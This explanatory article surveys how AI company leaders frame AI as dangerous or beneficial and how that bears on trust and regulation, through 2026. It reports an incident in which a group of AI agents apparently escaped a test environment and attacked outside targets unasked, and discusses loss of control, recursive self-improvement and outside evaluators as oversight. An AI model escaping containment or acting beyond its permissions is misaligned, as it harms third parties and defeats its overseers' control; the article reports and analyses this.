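# Doom and optimism in AI companies' public messages, and their effect on trust and regulation

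## What counts as doom or optimism framing?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) tell the public that it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off, and also that it could cure most diseases and make the world far richer. The most prominent speakers lead frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nvidia, which designs the chips that many of these models run on, also takes part in the debate. People disagree about how such messages affect public trust and the law, and about whether companies that sound worried behave more carefully.

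The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what AI might do if everything went right. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His list of results included "elimination of most cancer", reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

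Other signatories of the 2023 sentence include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, two Microsoft executives, two co-founders of xAI, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader from Meta had signed at the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagree about all three could sign it. The Center's modest stated aims were to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts take them seriously.

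Doom framing, or alarm, presents advanced AI mainly through catastrophic or extinction-level danger. Optimism framing, or reassurance, presents AI mainly through its benefits, or tells people that they fear it too much. Neither term implies that the speaker is wrong, so an accurate warning of extinction would still be doom framing. The terms describe messages rather than people, which matters because the labels for people are mostly insults. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects catastrophe from AI, and Amodei complains that people call him one because he talks so much about risk.

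The word "mainly" is open to interpretation. An essay that is nine-tenths warning may end hopefully, and a newspaper can take its headline from either part. The total number of alarming statements therefore depends on whether researchers count essays, paragraphs or headlines.

### Four kinds of message

Public debate tends to sort AI leaders into pessimists and optimists, which conflates four claims that differ in content and in the evidence that would support them. Amodei made all four in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he set out to map the dangers of powerful AI and propose defences against them.

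| Kind of message | What the speaker asserts | Example from Amodei's 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe | AI may kill people on a vast scale, or end human control for good | Capable systems that people cannot reliably control are "a recipe for existential danger" |
| Warning about jobs | AI will displace many workers | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years |
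| Claim that people exaggerate the danger | Other people's warnings go too far | "Avoid doomerism" |
| Promise of benefits | AI will make life much better | "A hugely better world on the other side" |

A forecast of catastrophe is doom framing. A promise of benefits or a claim that people exaggerate the danger is optimism framing. A warning about jobs is neither, though it can frighten people badly, because it concerns an economic harm that labour statistics will confirm or refute within a few years. Counting every gloomy remark as doom would mix warnings like this, which people can soon check, with forecasts of extinction, which no statistic can confirm in time to be of use.

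The claim that people exaggerate the danger is the hardest to classify, because it can appear within a warning. Amodei objects to those who treat catastrophe as inevitable, and to what he calls the quasi-religious tone of some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who in his view demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as an attempt to look like the sensible middle by "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Both descriptions seem fair. Amodei criticizes certainty and tone more than the idea that AI is dangerous, and he says the danger has grown. Still, the passage would give readers who had taken the blunter warnings seriously a reason to discount them.

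Altman mixes optimism and warnings in different proportions. In two blog posts from 2025, he imagined a world in which "we cure all diseases" (*Three Observations*) and forecast wildly abundant intelligence and energy (*The Gentle Singularity*). The second post also mentions "whole classes of jobs going away" and a need to solve safety problems, but it still counts as optimism framing because these problems take up only a few lines in a long account of gains.

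Sometimes one person expresses both doom and optimism. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity, along with his view that otherwise "it'll go really, really great". The column compared him with Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who uses "doomers" as an insult and expects a techno-utopia. It observed that both camps assume AI is enormously powerful. Neither frame covers the view that AI is useful, overhyped and fairly ordinary.

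### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when the aspects of a subject that a message stresses change people's opinions. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two ways political scientists use the term.

Equivalency framing states the same fact in two ways, such as "97% fat-free" and "3% fat". In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. A different group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that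 nobody would die. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option and 78% chose the gamble.

Emphasis framing draws attention to one consideration rather than another. Druckman gives the example of government spending on the poor, which may both help poor people get ahead and raise taxes. People tend to support more spending when they hear about the first effect and oppose it when they hear about the second.

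Almost everything AI companies say is emphasis framing, because an extinction warning and a promised cancer cure are different claims. Equivalency framing would mean wording the same claim in two ways, such as telling half an audience that AI has a 25% chance of destroying humanity (Amodei's upper estimate) and the other half that it has a 75% chance of not doing so.

The distinction affects how harshly to judge an audience that changes its mind. People who choose differently when the same outcome is described as "400 die" rather than "200 live" are making a mistake. But a voter who first thinks about extinction after hearing a chief executive mention it, and then wants stricter rules, may be reasoning quite well. Druckman concluded from the evidence then available that citizens mostly use frames competently, with isolated exceptions.

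When the head of an AI company says that its product might be lethal, the audience gets a new emphasis, as in textbook cases of framing, but also learns that the person who builds the product believes this. Any later change of opinion could be a response to either. Druckman distinguishes frames in communication (what a speaker stresses) from frames in thought (what a listener considers relevant). A tally of company statements measures the first, and a poll comes closer to measuring the second. A framing effect is the link between the two, so neither the tally nor the poll can establish it alone.

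### Existential risk and immediate harms

The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, but existential risk is broader. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defined it as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Besides extinction, he listed permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation with flaws that cannot be fixed, and a good start that is later ruined for ever. One of his examples of stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Amodei fears AI-enabled totalitarian states from which people cannot escape. Such a state would plausibly meet Bostrom's definition without killing everyone if it covered the world and never ended.

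Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also excludes disasters from which humanity recovers. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Doom framing includes warnings about such disasters, so it is broader than talk of existential risk.

Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe two competing stories about AI risk, one in which AI systems escape human control and another in which the urgent problems are biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In their survey, participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, which suggests that the public also treats them as different subjects.

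Speakers do not always separate doom from immediate harms. In the 2024 Axios column, the AI scholar Fei-Fei Li uses the phrase "catastrophic risks to society" for misinformation, workforce disruption, bias and privacy breaches. Her statement would count as doom framing in a search for "catastrophic", though every item on her list is an immediate harm.

Some of the untidiness comes from disagreement over which dangers deserve attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, singles out that editorial as an example of critics who want to push the subject aside. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already said when the statement came out that the world should deal with malicious use and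 misinformation now and also confront the possibility that later systems threaten human existence. Experiments can test whether people are able to worry about both at once.

### Trust, regulation and safety practice

People who claim that alarm "works" or "backfires" often don't say what it is supposed to achieve. Three outcomes matter, and each has parts that can change independently.

Trust can mean at least three things: trusting an AI system to give correct answers, trusting the company behind it to be competent, honest and mindful of the public interest, or trusting the government to keep both in check. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* lists trust in AI, views of AI labs, attitudes to regulation and concern about risks as separate themes in surveys of the American public.

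Regulation moves from public support to bills to enacted law. Most bills fail, and even a large majority in a poll may not lead to a bill. So evidence that a message raised public support for rules applies only to the first stage.

Safety practice is what a company does about risk, including how it tests its models, what it discloses, whether it delays a release, and whether it keeps its commitments. Signing a one-sentence statement or writing a long essay about danger does not count.

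Suppose a school nurse hears the head of an AI company say on the radio that the technology could wipe out humanity. She believes him, and she wants a law because she thinks someone who says this and keeps building the technology should not be left to police himself. She still asks a chatbot for recipes because she finds its answers reliable. The warning has raised her concern and her support for regulation and lowered her trust in the company, but it has not changed her trust in the product. Her representative has not introduced a bill, and the company has not changed how it tests its models. A pollster who asked her only whether she "trusts AI" would miss nearly all of these effects and non-effects.

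Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, while messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, do raise concern. If they are right, people may believe that AI could end the world and still not act on that belief.

### Why messages, opinion and law can rise together

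Suppose that over the same two years, company leaders warn more often, the public grows more worried and legislatures pass more AI laws. The warnings could have caused the worry, and the worry could have caused the laws, but the same pattern would appear if the danger had grown and all three groups had noticed.

Leaders say the danger has grown. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He cited the systems' progress. Three years earlier, AI could barely write a line of code, and now some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Workers and legislators could see such changes without hearing about them from a chief executive. If capable systems alarm both the people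 who build them and the people who use them, the two groups' fears will rise together even if neither listens to the other.

Influence can also run from the public to the companies. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the statement as affirming "growing public sentiment". The poll came before the statement, so many Americans were already worried when the executives signed, and the statement cannot have caused that result. Earlier warnings may have contributed to it, since prominent people had been warning about AI for months.

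The three also do not always rise together. Amodei thought that by 2025 and 2026 the political mood had shifted towards AI's opportunities, even though he believed the danger had increased.

In survey experiments, researchers randomly choose who reads which message, so the state of the technology is the same for every group and only the message differs. These experiments measure how a message shifts opinion, usually within minutes of reading. Researchers cannot randomly assign chief executives' speeches to legislatures, so evidence about the effect on law has to come from the order of events, comparisons between places, and the reasons lawmakers give.

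## What have AI company leaders said about danger and benefit?

### Warnings that came before the companies

Some of the people who now run AI companies warned about the technology before they had AI products to sell. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Two months later he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Sam Altman, then the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In December he and Musk helped found OpenAI.

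The open letter of January 2015 was much milder, and its public message was optimistic with a caveat. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, organised it. Musk signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. The signatories wanted more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. They thought AI might help to end disease and poverty, and called the dangers "potential pitfalls".

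In 2016, as a researcher at Google, Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. A year later, when he was working at OpenAI, he spoke more bluntly. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he saw no reason in principle why advanced AI could not destroy humanity, though he considered that the extreme end of a range of bad outcomes.

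### Reassurance from Meta, Amazon and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with Musk's warnings as early as July 2017. When a viewer of a live broadcast asked about them, he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". In a public letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was now in sight, and he promised a personal version for everyone. He conceded that it would raise "novel safety concerns", but wrote only a few lines about them.

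Amazon's leaders have been at least as optimistic. Jeff Bezos, its founder, spoke in 2017 of a golden age of AI. In December 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that powerful AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, told shareholders in 2024 that generative AI might be the largest technological change since cloud computing, and perhaps since the internet. But in June 2025, Jassy warned staff that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce within a few years. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose chief executive talks about AI's dangers far more than Bezos or Jassy does.

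When asked about Amodei's forecasts at a Paris technology conference in June 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says."

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk from 2023 to 2025

For six months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Altman sounded much as he had in 2015. In January 2023 he said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The next month, in the OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, he wrote that the company would operate as if the risks were existential, and that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to build new models. In May he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable systems, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

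By the end of 2024 Altman was much calmer. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for America's lead. He published his two most optimistic essays the same year. He did not withdraw his earlier warnings, but he gave them less space and drew different policy conclusions from them.

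Hassabis's message changed less. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. Musk's statements changed even less. In March 2023 he signed another Future of Life Institute letter, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. That July he announced xAI, his own company for building such models. The following year he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and said the likely good outcome outweighed that risk.

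### Amodei's warnings up to June 2026

Amodei gave his first big public warning as the head of Anthropic in July 2023, when he told the Senate that within two to three years AI systems might be able to help many more people carry out large biological attacks.

His optimistic essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, opens by explaining why he had said so little about benefits until then. He wrote that market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. He also thought that AI companies sounded like propagandists when they praised their own technology. By his own account, he had stressed danger because he thought talking about it was more useful, so that emphasis doesn't show how he weighed danger against benefit.

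In May 2025 he gave Axios the forecast about entry-level white-collar work that he would repeat in January 2026, and said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. He described a future in which cancer was cured, the economy grew by 10% a year and a fifth of people had no work.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* followed on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. One remedy was to keep advanced chips away from China. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that the coming years would probably decide who built powerful AI first, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during that time.

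By June, Amodei wanted binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency rules, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. It had supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed governments and banks.

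He based his proposal for regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He thought stricter measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to write them yet.

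The June essay is also quite optimistic. Amodei wanted regulators to approve new medicines faster, because he expected AI to produce many more of them and feared that a seven-to-eight-year approval process would delay them. He repeated his warning about lasting job losses but denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He was asking for tighter rules on AI itself and looser ones on what it helps to invent, which makes sense only if one believes that AI is both dangerous and beneficial.

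### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei first asked the industry to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, in favour of having the means to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

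His own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September. He begins with the benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then asks companies to improve their models more slowly and gives two reasons for changing his mind.

The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wrote that this had been speeding up progress across the industry, including at Anthropic, since roughly that summer. If nobody checked this process, AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it.

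His second reason is an accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei accepted that the damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, picked this out as the claim that readers could test. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so his warning is far easier to check than an undated percentage chance of extinction. Amodei also told other companies not to treat the accident as OpenAI's problem alone, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

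His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report accidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Competition law may forbid some such agreements, so governments would have to help.
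3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

According to Parekh's summary, Amodei would tie the second step to "checkpoints". For example, a model that could break out of the usual protective software would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release. He preferred checkpoints to caps on computing power, which he thought companies could game more easily. For the third step, he thought an agreement with China to ban the use of AI for biological weapons was feasible, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, because a larger American lead would give democracies more time to be cautious.

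In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which was to let outside evaluators watch its work. It made no promise about how fast it would go. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from cuts for security, legal and commercial reasons, and could say publicly when a cut mattered. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to spend at least $1 billion on such evaluation over five years. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled how to fund the evaluators. By 15 October a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

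Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when Musk and others asked for one. He said nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

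That argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for politics, because Amodei also says that slowing down would give the public time to deliberate, and he complains in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act. Both would have been reasons to start early. He replies in the same essay that lawmakers in 2023 could not have known which dangers to legislate against and might well have written useless rules. The disagreement is about whether institutions can prepare for a danger before they know what form it will take.

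Readers could take a message of danger or of benefit from the September essay. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quoted its passage on curing diseases and creating abundance, while *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) quoted its demand to slow down. On balance, the essay counts as doom framing because the danger is why it was written.

### Who agreed and who did not

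Altman replied the same day, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The order of events suggests that Amodei had not persuaded him. On 6 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for an industry slowdown. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Both companies had seen the same accident and the same acceleration, which may be enough to explain why their leaders changed course in the same fortnight.

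Over the next few days, Altman said that slowing down would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). In a post declaring himself on "Team Humanity", he named two dangers: losing control of powerful systems, and letting a few people or organisations control them. He also wanted independent auditors and shared standards (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, and said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down (Constantin, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, 2026).

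Altman, Amodei and Huang all spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco run by the software company Salesforce. Altman said it was dangerous for a company to be cautious only if its rivals slowed down first. *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account of the event by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), called his position contradictory. But a company can consistently prefer that everyone slow down together and accept that it must not release something dangerous if the others refuse. Huxiu also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body.

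The other leaders who endorsed Amodei's position committed to less than Altman, who had promised to let outsiders into the building. According to Gibson, Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated that he considered artificial general intelligence a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Parekh listed Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as having agreed with Amodei. The Korean report *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (정, 2026) was more cautious, saying only that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had expressed sympathy with Amodei's concerns.

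Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that customers will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so companies already have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", meaning more likely to do what people intend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported that he gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse agent over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he said. Some of his senior staff seem to disagree with him. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement in July.

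At Dreamforce, Huang called safety an engineering problem. He said that a company should pause and fix its product if it finds the product unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" and did not have to choose between speed and safety. He also told the audience that no new laws were necessary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He rejected forecasts of mass unemployment and expected AI to create jobs.

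Both men have a point about products. A chatbot that disobeys its users will lose them, and Meta held back Muse though no law or agreement required it. But the July accident happened during testing, and its victims were not OpenAI's customers. Market pressure depends on buyers noticing a fault, and a rule against shipping unsafe products applies only at the end of development. Neither would have protected Hugging Face, and neither restrains a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

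A few days after Dreamforce, Huang told CBS News that AI had a 0% chance of ending the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treated this as a hardening of his position. Earlier, at the All-In Summit, an event for technology investors, President Trump telephoned Huang on stage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang declined to use that word, but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that a company that felt out of control should pause or pace itself.

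There is little evidence that Huang changed his mind. Dina dates the summit to August, but the Korean report dates it to 14 September, less than a week before the CBS interview. At Dreamforce, Huang had told companies both to pause when a product was unsafe and to run fast otherwise. His 0% also conflicts less than it appears to with other executives' warnings of extinction, since few of them have said that it will come by 2030. But he does rule out something that they say nobody can rule out, and Dina observed that the frontier companies publish risk estimates and never use zero.

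In *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, Stan (2026) reported that Huang pressed Amodei about his warnings there and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". Anthropic later said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Speed limits and capability limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the whole industry. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He still considered stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would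 lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

This time Anthropic did accept limits on its own speed. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The voluntary 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

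The sequel also returns to an idea from *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential every time. The complaint is fair about the introduction. Careful work can reduce many risks from current systems, but this does not show that it can make the risks from much more capable systems very small. Amodei's 2023 estimate of up to 25% is hard to compare with "very small", because he gave the estimate without conditions, while "very small" depended on good decisions.

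OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, praised AI's contribution to science and medicine and called it imperative to keep building smarter systems. They also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

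Both proposals use the language of caution, but Amodei wants to limit how fast AI improves so that safety research can keep up, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how far it gets ahead of people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, a problem that better safety research might not solve. Altman has returned to a position close to the one he took in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

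| Company and main speaker | Main message by period | Representative quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | 2023: biological attacks. 2024: great benefits. 2025: job losses. 2026: serious danger, binding law, then slower progress | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (2026) |
| OpenAI (Altman) | 2015 to 2023: possible extinction. Late 2024 and 2025: abundance and lighter rules. 2026: slower progress and limits on superintelligence | "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (2026) |
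| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | 2015 to 2025: serious risks and great benefits together. 2026: sympathy with Amodei's concerns | "We must take the risks of AI as seriously as other major global challenges" (2023) |
| xAI (Musk) | 2014 to 2026: grave danger, though in 2024 he thought a good outcome more likely | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (2014) |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 2017: doomsday talk is irresponsible. 2025: superintelligence for everyone. 2026: market incentives favour safety | "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned" (2026) |
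| Nvidia (Huang) | 2025: disagreement with Amodei's forecasts. 2026: safety is an engineering problem that needs no new laws or slowdown | "run as fast as they can" (2026) |
| Amazon (Bezos, Jassy) | 2017 to 2024: a golden age and a historic change in technology. 2025: fewer office jobs | "much more likely to help us and save us" (Bezos, 2023) |

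## How do AI leaders describe the public's fears?

Executives who disagree about how dangerous AI is also disagree about why the public fears it. They have offered five explanations, each implying a different remedy. Some executives hold more than one.

| Explanation of the public's fear | What a company should do if this is true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomers" spread it | Tone down talk of extinction and help to prevent radicalisation | People who hear more from such groups are more afraid, and readier to excuse violence, than similar people who hear less |
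| AI executives spread it | Warn less in public | Fear rises after executives' warnings, mostly among people who heard them |
| Companies explain the benefits badly | Explain them better | People who learn about the benefits become less afraid and stay that way |
| People have distrusted companies and governments for decades | Deliver benefits before promising more | Distrust that predates the AI boom predicts who fears AI now |
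| The fear is reasonable | Reduce the harm and accept outside control | Fear falls where companies change what they do, whatever they say |

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The fire injured nobody. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. The document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing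 has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*, Angelo (2026) quoted Lehane describing two extremes: people who expect everyone to live in beachside homes and paint watercolours, and "the doomers", who have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".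 The investor Garry Tan called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the case more carefully to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. This is plausible, since someone who is certain that a few companies are about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified to stop them. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, disagreed with blaming the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said that preventing this takes constant effort.

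Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

The accused man had only slight links to activist groups. Tan calls him a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most dangerous AI. PauseAI denies that he was a member. It says he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was firmly told it would. He evidently sought out people who shared his fear of extinction, but these groups seem to have discouraged violence.

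One man who may have been psychotic is poor evidence about why millions of people dislike AI, and his attack was not typical of the violence. Days before it, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note that read "No data centers", though police had not announced a motive. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Neighbours mostly object to data centres because of power bills and noise, not fear of extinction.

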